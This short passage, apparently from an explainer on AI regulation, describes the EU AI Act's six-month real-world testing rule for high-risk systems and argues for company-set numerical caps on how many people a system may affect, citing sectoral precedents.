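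As adopted in 2024, the Act also allows high-risk systems to be tested in real-world conditions for up to six months before they go on sale, with a possible six-month extension. It requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the systems' decisions during a test. The time limit doesn't restrict how many people a test can affect, and a fast system could affect far more in six months than a slow one.

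Numerical limits are easier to find in rules for particular industries than in general AI laws. Examples include Europe's throttle on repeated trades and the US limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. A general AI law has to cover both medical software and recruitment tools, and no single unit of exposure would suit both. Lawmakers could instead require each company to choose its own cap, justify the figure and show that the system stops when it reaches the cap. US brokers already set their own thresholds under the market access rule.
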